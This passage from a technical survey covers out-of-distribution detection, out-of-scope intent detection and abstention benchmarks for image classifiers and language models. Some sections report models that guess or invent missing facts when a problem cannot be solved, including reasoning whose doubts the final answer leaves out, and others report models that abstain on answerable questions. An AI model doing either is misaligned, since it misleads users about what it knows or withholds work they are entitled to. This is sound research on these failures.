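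The new method, BBAS, shows why changes that improve the rejection of far unknowns may not improve the rejection of near ones. It sorts each class's training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest values of many measurements inside the network for each cluster. It then counts how many of a new image's measurements fall outside the ranges for the best-fitting cluster. On CIFAR-100, adding measurements from earlier layers raised the far AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered the near AUROC from 0.796 to 0.771. Early layers respond to edges, colours and small textures. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has much the same edges and textures as photographs of familiar animals, so the extra measurements mostly add noise.

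Averaging over near and far unknowns hides this difference. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) report an average AUROC of 0.887 for ASH on ImageNet over five test sets, the highest in their comparison. Yahiaoui and colleagues report separate figures for ASH of 0.782 on the two near sets and 0.957 on the three far ones.

Averages can also hide differences between known classes. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, compared the easiest tenth of ImageNet's classes with the hardest tenth. As the threshold got stricter, accuracy on the hard classes collapsed under both softmax and a stronger recent score, so rejecting more unknowns came largely at the expense of a few categories. Their own score divides the top logit by how far the image's features depart from what is normal for the predicted class:

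$$\gamma = \frac{z_c}{\sum_d |\varphi_d - \mu_{c,d}| / \sigma_{c,d}}$$

Here z_c is the logit of the predicted class c, φ_d is the image's value for feature d, and μ and σ are that feature's mean and standard deviation among training images of class c. If two images have the same logit but one departs twice as far from its class, that one gets half the score. Each class has its own σ, so images from a varied class aren't penalised for that variety, and accuracy on the hard classes held up better.

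### Known objects and unfamiliar styles in the test images

Older benchmark scores are less trustworthy than these, partly because some of the supposedly unknown images showed known things. In *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the usual test sets for ImageNet and found that more than half of the images in some of them contained an object from one of the thousand known classes. They built NINCO as a replacement and checked every image in it for such objects.

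Suppose half of the images labelled "unknown" in a benchmark actually show known objects, and a perfect detector rejects every true unknown and treats the rest like any other known image. It always ranks known images above true unknowns, but ranks them above mislabelled images only half the time, so its AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it seems to accept 47.5% of unknowns, although it actually accepts none. A worse detector could score higher by rejecting known objects in unusual photographs.

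The other problem inflates detectors' scores. A detector can score well by responding to a difference in style rather than to a new category, as with the ImageNet and Places images discussed earlier. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD to separate the two, using new categories with as little change in style as they could manage. They found that detectors responded more to covariate shift, such as a change in style, than to new categories, and that recent methods hardly improved on the softmax baseline once style no longer helped.

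Current benchmarks have dealt with the first problem better than the second. OpenOOD now uses NINCO, but its far sets still include close-up textures and, for CIFAR, handwritten digits. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the far sets as having both covariate and semantic shift, and the near sets as having only semantic shift. Results on the near sets therefore better indicate how well a system rejects a new category photographed with the same camera.

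### Does a better classifier reject better?

In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?*, Vaze and colleagues (2022) found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. They argued that builders could improve rejection just by improving the classifier. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, they even argued that a good classifier with a threshold on its logits is enough. If so, operators would not need special methods for rejection.

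Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, object that the earlier studies compared networks of different designs and sizes. A larger network may be better at both tasks without one causing the other. They therefore kept the design (ResNet-50) and training set (ImageNet) fixed and varied only the training method. They tested the resulting 56 networks with 21 rejection scores on 8 sets of unknowns.

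Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), AUROC rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated). Among more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues call this a rise followed by a fall, which is correct, but the fall is so slight that "no relation" describes it nearly as well. Most of the networks on the rising side were adversarially trained, which makes a network resistant to deliberately altered images but somewhat less accurate. Few operators would choose such a network for ordinary use, so the range where accuracy does predict rejection matters least to them.

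The effect on some scores was larger than the average. SCALE and ReAct, which cuts off unusually high feature values, did much worse on the more accurate networks, while several other scores did little or no worse. Some modern training methods blend pairs of images or paste part of one image into another. This improves accuracy, but it also compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. The scores that worsen most are those that depend on a particular pattern of activations. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, but an operator could easily be using one of the networks on which it does poorly.

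Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The type of unknown explained 34%, and the pairing of training method and score explained 21%, far more than either did alone. A score tested on one standard network may therefore perform quite differently on an operator's own network.

Their data also suggest why higher accuracy improves rejection. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.907 for separating unknowns from correctly classified known images, but only 0.677 for separating them from misclassified ones. Misclassified images tend to get low confidence, as unknowns do, so the softmax score often fails to tell them apart. If those two figures stayed fixed and accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise from 0.815 to 0.861, even though the network had become no better at separating unknowns from either group. GRAM, a score that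 uses feature statistics from many layers, had an AUROC of 0.897 against both groups, so higher accuracy would not raise its overall AUROC in this way.

The two positions therefore disagree less than they seem to. Across networks of different designs, the more accurate ones usually do reject better, as Li, Lu and colleagues also found with their 54 models. But when only the training method changes, higher accuracy is not evidence of better rejection. The main limitation is that nearly all of this evidence comes from ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues report only a preliminary check on vision transformers, which gave consistent results.

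### Aircraft, birds and insects

In many specialised uses, almost every unknown input resembles the known categories. A system that identifies aircraft will mostly be given images of aircraft, and it should reject the variants missing from its list.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants. Of the unknown images that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, a system with a ResNet-50 and a softmax threshold accepted 48%. With DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained model, that figure rose to 87%, while the share of known aircraft accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%.

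This doesn't establish that DINOv2 accepts more unknown aircraft overall, because the group of confidently classified unknowns differs between networks and the thresholds weren't matched. But many screening processes send only doubtful cases to a human reviewer, so nobody will catch the confident mistakes. An overall rate can also hide these mistakes. On a collection of bird species, the DINOv2 system accepted 16% of all unknowns but 44% of those it was confident about.

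As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose checking the predicted class more closely, using four tests. The image must lie near that class's training examples, and clearly nearer to them than to any other class's. Most of its neighbours must also belong to the class, and it must be nearer to the class's centre than to any other. Only the weakest of the four results counts, so a good result on one test can't make up for a failure on another. The system then combines this weakest result with a measure of how far the image lies outside the main directions in which known images vary.

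On hard ImageNet unknowns, this system accepted 34% of the confident ones while rejecting 24% of known images. The softmax threshold did much worse, accepting 76% of the confident unknowns while rejecting 26% of known images. To reduce acceptance to 7% on aircraft, this system had to reject 70% of the known aircraft.

Insect monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale, since a camera can photograph species that nobody has described. *Open-Insect* (2025), a benchmark for detecting species absent from training, evaluates scores computed from already trained classifiers, as well as methods that change the training or add auxiliary images. The simple scores from trained classifiers remained a strong baseline.

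### Apple leaves and an easy kind of unknown

Results in a specialised domain can also make rejection look more accurate than it is. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases. The unknowns were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near set, the one most similar to the leaves. For some methods, Shah also used 1,600 varied photographs of other things in training.

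| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | none | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | none | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| "Other" class | 1,600 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The softmax baseline was worse than chance on cars and on flowers, where its AUROC was 0.415 (the paper's text gives 0.58, which is still poor). The classifier's features contained more information than its outputs, since using them to measure the distance to the nearest training images gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers. Replacing softmax with a separate output for each of the five categories also helped a lot, even without training on any examples of unknowns, because all five outputs can then be low at once.

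According to Shah, the best practical method is energy fine-tuning, which trains the network to give outliers higher energy than known images. He treats the "other" class only as an upper bound because it needs labelled unknowns during training. That reason is unconvincing, because outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 photographs and also treated them as unknowns.

A better explanation for the near-perfect scores is that the test was easy. Close-up photographs of apple leaves are all much alike, and cars, textures and flowers differ from them in many ways. The unknowns a grower would encounter include diseases missing from the training set and leaves from other kinds of tree, but the test had neither. The ImageNet protocols described earlier are probably a better guide to those cases. In them, an "other" class did little to help reject unknown animals when the known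 classes were dogs.

Cars were about as hard to reject as flowers for most methods, although no person would confuse a car with a leaf. People's sense of which categories are similar doesn't reliably predict which ones a network will mistake for known classes.

### Scoring wrong answers and unknown inputs together

An operator usually wants the system to withhold an answer if the input is unknown or the label would be wrong. AUROC and FPR95 measure only how well a system separates known from unknown inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues propose a combined measure. Their system computes two scores for each image, one for whether it is unknown and one for whether the label is likely to be right, and accepts the image only if both scores pass their thresholds.

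Precision is then the share of accepted images that are known and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of all known images that the system accepts and labels correctly. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images. The system accepts 700 known images, labels 650 of them correctly, and also accepts 200 unknown ones. Precision is 650/900, or 72%, recall is 65%, and F1 is 0.68. The proposed measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds gives.

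On CIFAR-100 with near unknowns, softmax confidence alone scored 0.674, and adding the best of the specialised scores raised the result only to 0.677. With far unknowns, the result rose from 0.570 to 0.592. On ImageNet, the gains were about 0.002 for near unknowns and 0.006 for far ones. When mistakes on known classes also count, the softmax baseline is hard to beat because low confidence is a good predictor of mistakes.

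Improving the training helped more than improving the scoring method. A set of training changes that Li, Sha and colleagues call SURE+ raised the result with softmax alone to 0.707 for near unknowns and 0.614 for far ones, while accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. This gives some support to Vaze and colleagues, although part of that support comes from the measure itself, which directly rewards correct labels.

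DS-F1 is also optimistic, because researchers choose both thresholds using the test images. In one experiment, they set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unknowns and then tested on handwritten digits. F1 was 0.260, compared with 0.319 for the best thresholds on that test. Using two scores together still did better than softmax alone, which got 0.244. F1 also depends on how many unknowns the test contains, so figures from different test sets aren't comparable.

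### What "unknown" means after web-scale pretraining

All of these tests assume that someone can list the categories the classifier has learned. That is no longer possible for models like CLIP, which learned from images and captions collected on the web and have no fixed list of classes. The user supplies candidate labels as text, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model measures how well each one matches the image.

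A category can therefore be outside the operator's list and still be familiar to the model. An aeroplane is an unwanted input for a cat-and-dog service built on CLIP, but the web images CLIP was trained on almost certainly included many aeroplanes. This helps the operator, who can add "a photo of an aeroplane" as a label to reject without collecting any pictures. But it makes evaluation harder, because it is difficult to check which test categories the web images already contain.

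Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, respond by defining "unknown" separately for each model. A concept is unknown to a model if the match between a picture of it and its name doesn't exceed a threshold. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 concepts in seven groups, including recent developments, fictional things, concepts from less represented cultures, and pictures containing text that conflicts with what they show.

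Each model's threshold comes from 2,000 ordinary images, such as digits and pets. Each image is scored by its best match among 553 of the concept names, and the threshold is set so that about 5% of ordinary images would exceed it. This is the conformal method described earlier. A model recognises a benchmark picture if the match with the picture's own concept is above the threshold.

The best of the 37 models, a large one from the EVA-CLIP family, scored 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 pictures and 59.6% on a harder subset of 14,285. On the harder subset, the models averaged 69% for fictional things but only 25% for fine-grained categories and textures.

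Newer models weren't consistently better. Average recognition on the harder subset was 48% for models from 2022, 41% for 2023 and 52% for 2025. These averages are weak evidence about progress, because the 2023 group includes models trained on very little data, one of which scored 0.5%, and the 2025 group has only four models. Within one family, the newer SigLIP2 averaged 52%, compared with 45% for SigLIP.

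The harder subset has a more serious weakness, which is that some of its pictures may not show their assigned concept. Luo and colleagues chose it by keeping the pictures that one CLIP model matched poorly with that concept. Some match poorly because the concept is hard to recognise, but others may do so because the web search returned the wrong thing. The researchers removed unusable files by hand but left ordinary search errors to the later filters, and this last filter would tend to keep them. Web images make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the harder subset, which is consistent with this problem but doesn't prove it. The selection is also sensitive to its settings. Changing just one of the other filters' thresholds by up to 5% produced subsets ranging from 4,967 to 16,786 pictures.

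The benchmark also measures how well models recognise concepts, which doesn't show how accurately they reject unknown ones. A model can fail to recognise a concept and still correctly reject the picture, or recognise a concept that the operator wants rejected. It can also match a picture to the right name better than to any other, yet reject it because the score is below the threshold. All 37 models are of the CLIP type, the newest from 2025, so the results don't cover assistants that use words to answer questions about images.

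In a supplementary test, Luo and colleagues treated pictures of cats and dogs as known and the benchmark pictures as unknown, and measured how well confidence separated them. The AUROC was about the same for the full set (0.830) and the harder subset (0.831), even though the subset's pictures were much harder to recognise. With the small, blurry images of CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

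## Benchmarks in language: unsupported requests and unanswerable questions

Language systems receive two kinds of input that they should decline. A bank's chatbot may get a request it has no function for, and a general assistant may get a question that nobody could answer from the information given. Unsupported requests are much like pictures from a new category, but unanswerable questions often aren't, so a system that handles one kind well may handle the other badly.

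### Requests outside the list

Many chatbots use intent detection, in which a classifier assigns each message one intent from a fixed list, such as checking a balance or freezing a card. A request for anything else is out of scope, and the chatbot should reply that it can't help or pass the user to a person.

The usual test is CLINC150, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Paid online workers wrote 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests such as "how are my sports teams doing". Even when prompts were designed to elicit out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the responses were out of scope.

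The test set has 4,500 supported and 1,000 unsupported requests. Builders may train on 100 unsupported requests, or 250 in one version of the dataset. The unsupported requests for training and testing came from different writing prompts, so the test mostly covers topics that the training examples don't. That makes the test requests closer to unknown unknowns than to known unknowns, though workers wrote both sets in the same style.

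BERT, a small language network from 2018, labelled 96.9% of supported requests correctly. But it rejected only 40.3% of unsupported requests with an "other" class trained on 100 examples of them, and 52.3% with a threshold on its top probability. This share is called out-of-scope recall, and it equals 100% minus the unknown acceptance rate. Training the "other" class on 250 examples raised recall to 59.2%. Large amounts of unrelated text did not replace such examples. A separate classifier that only decided whether a request was supported rejected 40.4% after training on the same 250 examples plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences.

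### How overall accuracy hides the errors

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the supported requests and 250 out-of-scope ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model that Anthropic has since replaced, got no training examples, only the list of intents and the option of answering "out of scope".

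| Result on the test set | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Supported requests labelled correctly | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Unsupported requests rejected | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Unsupported requests accepted, of 1,000 | 419 | 144 |
| Supported requests rejected, of 4,500 | about 10 | about 160 |

The two systems have almost the same overall accuracy, but RoBERTa accepts nearly three times as many unsupported requests. Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference because 82% of the test requests are supported, so small gains on them outweigh large losses on unsupported requests.

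The bottom row, derived from the published F1 scores, shows that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 0.2% of supported requests and Claude about 3.5%. With a stricter setting, RoBERTa would have rejected more requests, both supported and unsupported. Rodrigues and Vas didn't compare the systems at equal false rejection rates, so some of Claude's advantage may come from rejecting more requests overall. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so Claude's training data may have included it.

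Another advantage of Claude was that its list of intents could be changed without retraining. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 intents and tested it on the other 75, it got none right, because it had no outputs for them. Claude got 93.9% right once the new list was in its instructions. But Claude took about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

### Requests that resemble supported ones

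Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are very different from the categories a system is meant to recognize. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them for *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* and found that only four were related to banking and none to credit cards. By contrast, customers would mostly ask a bank's chatbot about banking.

They therefore built a harder test. They removed five of the 15 banking intents in CLINC150, choosing ones that resembled some of the other ten. For example, asking when a bill is due resembles asking how large it is. They trained RoBERTa on five examples of each remaining intent and rejected any request for which its confidence fell below a threshold. This rejected 97.0% of the unrelated requests but only 78.4% of requests with the removed intents, so the unknown acceptance rate rose from 3.0% to 21.6%.

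Even the higher rate is probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for the related requests on other examples of the same five intents. That made those intents known unknowns, whereas an operator would have no such examples.

Shared vocabulary explains only part of the confusion. Zhang and colleagues hid the five words that the two bill intents had most in common, including "bill" and "pay". Given a question about when a water bill was due, RoBERTa still predicted the "bill balance" intent with 84% confidence. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which uses the internal features of language models to detect out-of-scope text, also found near unknowns substantially harder to detect than far ones.

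### Small encoders

An encoder is a network that turns a sentence into features. Encoders are cheap to run, so researchers keep looking for better ways to reject requests with them. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use one with only 22 million parameters in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*. Their method splits each intent's training requests into two clusters and draws a boundary around each at radius

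$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's centre to its own requests. The system rejects a new request that falls outside every boundary.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on CLINC150, treating some intents as known and the rest as unknown. The out-of-scope F1 score, which combines the share of unsupported requests rejected with the share of rejections that are right, was 95.0% with a quarter of the intents known, 92.0% with half and 87.1% with three quarters. They attribute the fall to more overlap in meaning as the number of known intents grows.

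The fall could also be partly due to how F1 is calculated. As more intents become known, a smaller share of test requests is unsupported, and F1 drops even if both error rates stay the same. For example, a detector that rejects 90% of unsupported requests and 10% of supported ones has an F1 of 93% when three quarters of requests are unsupported, but 82% when one quarter are.

Despite its high out-of-scope F1 scores, the method did worse on known intents than an older one, DA-ADB. With three quarters of intents known, its average F1 on those intents was 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for DA-ADB, whose out-of-scope F1 was only 1.1 points lower. Xu and colleagues blame the classifiers that label a request after it has passed the boundary test, but the boundary itself is probably a cause too. They set λ to 0.5 on CLINC150, so if the distances were normally distributed, about 31% of a cluster's own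 training requests would lie outside its boundary, although some might fall inside a neighbouring one.

Rejecting more unknowns doesn't always have this drawback. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) combine two encoders in *DROID* and train a small classifier on their features. The negative training examples are of two kinds: blends of known intents, and questions from an unrelated dataset. DROID sets its threshold using only known requests. They report that it improves F1 over earlier methods by 6% to 15% on known intents and 8% to 20% on out-of-scope ones.

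### Sending doubtful requests to a larger model

A chatbot can use a small classifier for most messages and send only the uncertain ones to a large language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*.

1. A small classifier, already in use in a commercial chatbot, picks the most likely intents.
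2. A separate score measures how poorly the message fits the patterns in the training data.
3. If the score is above a threshold, an eight-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, receives descriptions of the top three intents and either chooses one or answers "out of scope".

Zaera and colleagues trained the large model to reject out-of-scope requests without showing it any. They paired ordinary requests with three wrong intents each and gave "out of scope" as the right answer.

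They tested the system on 6,492 real messages from the chatbot's users. When every message went to the large model, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so the chatbot could have handled nearly half of the rejected messages. Claude scored much higher on CLINC150, with 86% recall and about 84% precision. The systems differ, but real messages are probably also harder than requests that paid workers wrote for a test.

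Routing can miss unsupported requests, because any that the small classifier labels with high confidence never reach the large model. This did little harm here, as overall F1 was 0.857 with moderate routing and 0.850 when every message went to the large model.

Routing a classifier's uncertain cases to a large language model can also make rejection worse. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) tested this in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, using dialogue from television shows with 30 intents. BERT alone, with ten training examples per intent, had an out-of-scope F1 of 49%. The score fell to 9% when they sent BERT's uncertain cases to Llama 3 70B. Those cases included most of the out-of-scope ones, and Llama tended to assign them a listed intent instead of rejecting them.

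But BERT scored higher partly because it rejected too much. It labelled only 11% of in-scope lines correctly, compared with 37% after routing. Many lines also fit several intents, and people given ten examples of each intent reached an out-of-scope F1 of only 63%. On a smaller set of conversations with a hospital robot, Castillo-López and colleagues raised the out-of-scope F1 from BERT's 41% to 45% by using a different large model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and giving it a shorter list of likely intents.

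### Questions that have no reliable answer

A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of intents, but it still receives questions that it should not answer definitively. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much medicine to give. The prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response would ask for it.

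*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Each unanswerable question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, concerns events after the model's training, depends on personal opinion, lacks necessary context, or leaves the user's intention unclear. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what can't be answered. Another language model classifies the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

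Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since superseded. Abstention recall was near perfect on a dataset called Known Unknowns (unrelated to this report's use of the term) and near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary versions they were built from. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models think for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of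 model.

### What has changed in 2026

Newer models can abstain much more reliably, at least on some tasks. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about land change in satellite images. Each model made three attempts at each of 12 questions for which the evidence is insufficient, and ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs. The table also shows how often five models abstained on questions that could be answered, either by recognising something in an image or by calculation.

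| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions | Abstained on calculation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Several models now err mainly by abstaining too often, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found that the older models seldom abstained when they should have answered. GPT-6 Astra got all 36 insufficient-evidence runs right, but it also abstained in more than a third of runs on recognition questions, usually after only two or three steps and without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both measures. The test has only 12 unanswerable questions, too few to show how either model would handle the full range in AbstentionBench.

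High abstention rates are useful only alongside a control. As a control, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong option in its place. A model that can detect the missing answer should abstain more often the second time, whereas one that abstains regardless of the options will do so about equally often both times.

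Models still do poorly on other tasks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions that a robot could not properly carry out. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have referred to several objects. Within the GPT 5.4 family, larger models were no better, and more reasoning reduced abstention.

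The effect of reasoning training has also persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions and again found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered. They also produced long chains of reasoning for questions they should have declined. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that developers can avoid the problem, but they don't show that every new model avoids it.

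### Signs that a model registers the problem and answers anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because nothing in its computation marks the question as faulty, or because such a signal exists but doesn't affect the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) tested this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* by giving five open reasoning models mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They instructed the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the other cases, the models invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

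Liu and colleagues then looked for signs that the models recognized unsolvable problems. They interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had never finished, it answered "I don't know" at one of these points. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was more than 80% accurate for most of the models.

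These results support the second explanation, but "err knowingly" is too strong. Liu and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, so, like the oracles described earlier, it shows only what information the features contain. The model may not be able to use that information. The probe may also have picked up traces of how the problems were edited. In another part of the study, Liu and colleagues asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

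Liu and colleagues still put the signal to use by building a system that monitors it during reasoning and prompts the model to abstain when the signal is strong. This raised abstention on the unsolvable problems to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

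Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets 8 of them right, so it scores 68 despite giving 32 wrong answers, and a developer who selects models by this score will choose it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

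Guessing can raise a model's accuracy score even on questions it shouldn't be able to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions about web pages published after a model's training data ends. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on these questions without access to the pages, whereas abstaining would have scored zero for accuracy.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs λ points and a guess has probability p of being right, guessing is worthwhile only when

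$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule again, applied to a test score. In the example, the guessing model would score 68 − 96 = −28, and the abstaining one would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. But stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions may not change a model's behaviour. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 11 open models with stated scoring rules. Under the rule that makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, ten of the 11 had a negative average score, so they would have done better by never answering (four of the ten were close to zero). Yet the models' own estimates of whether an answer was right distinguished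 right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.88. For ten of the models, applying a threshold to those estimates gave a better score than letting the model choose when to answer.

Changing the reward during training has a larger effect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B full credit for expressing uncertainty as well as for being right. The model rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers therefore fell from more than 70% of all questions to about 27%, while right answers fell slightly, to about 18%.

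Rewarding abstention can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) found that a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often led models to abstain on every question. Early in training, most of a model's answers are wrong, so abstaining is the quickest way to improve its score. The model then stops attempting answers, which it needs to do in order to learn. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reported better results with moderate rewards for abstaining, particularly in larger models.

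### When an unanswerable question is not a new category

These rewards teach a model to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, which is different from recognising an unfamiliar kind of input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. A question about a birthday is familiar, and the model lacked only the fact. The question about the dog's medicine is also familiar, but the owner left out a number.

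One of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests is to create a contact for the user's mother. Any phone assistant with access to contacts could do this. The request is out of scope only because it isn't on the list of requests that the benchmark's chatbot supports.

A model's uncertainty about its answer is also a poor guide to whether the question is answerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions in five open models, and found that the signal that separates answerable from unanswerable questions differs from the one that separates right from wrong answers. A single confidence threshold can't represent both. Boult and colleagues made the same objection to treating uncertain inputs as unknown.

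Some unanswerable questions resemble unknown unknowns, especially those about events after a model's training. Others are known unknowns, because developers can collect questions with false premises or missing facts and train on them. A high score on AbstentionBench could therefore mean that a developer covered the benchmark's six types of question well, while giving little evidence about types it leaves out.

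The BART experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, should be interpreted with the same care. They count every accepted test input as an error, including more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. But SNLI, the set of caption pairs, has the same three labels as the training set, Multi-NLI. Only the other test set, QNLI, involves a new task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The paper's main text gives an acceptance rate above 92% for QNLI, while its detailed results give 83% to 88%. On either figure, the model assigned one of its three labels to the great majority of inputs from a task it had never trained on.

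## From benchmark scores to errors in operation

Suppose an image-recognition service receives a million inputs a day, and 0.1% of them come from unknown categories. Its detector wrongly rejects 5% of known inputs and accepts 60% of unknown ones. Such a detector is not unusually bad, since the usual way of setting thresholds can lead detectors to accept 60% to 96% of unknown inputs on the OpenOOD benchmark (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024, *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*).

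| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 949,050 | 49,950 | 999,000 |
| Unknown inputs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Only 400 of the 50,350 rejections (0.8%) are real unknowns. If a person took one minute to check each rejection, the service would need about 105 people working eight-hour days, and each would see a real unknown about once every two hours.

A much better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught 99% of unknowns at the same false rejection rate, 990 of 50,940 rejections would be real, or 1.9%. Write α for the share of inputs that are unknown, R_u for the share of unknown inputs that the system rejects, and R_k for the false rejection rate. Then

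$$\text{share of rejections that are real unknowns} = \frac{\alpha R_u}{\alpha R_u + (1-\alpha) R_k}$$

When unknowns are rare, false rejections of known inputs can outnumber correct rejections of unknowns. For half of the rejections to be correct, the detector that catches 99% of unknowns would need a false rejection rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the usual 5%.

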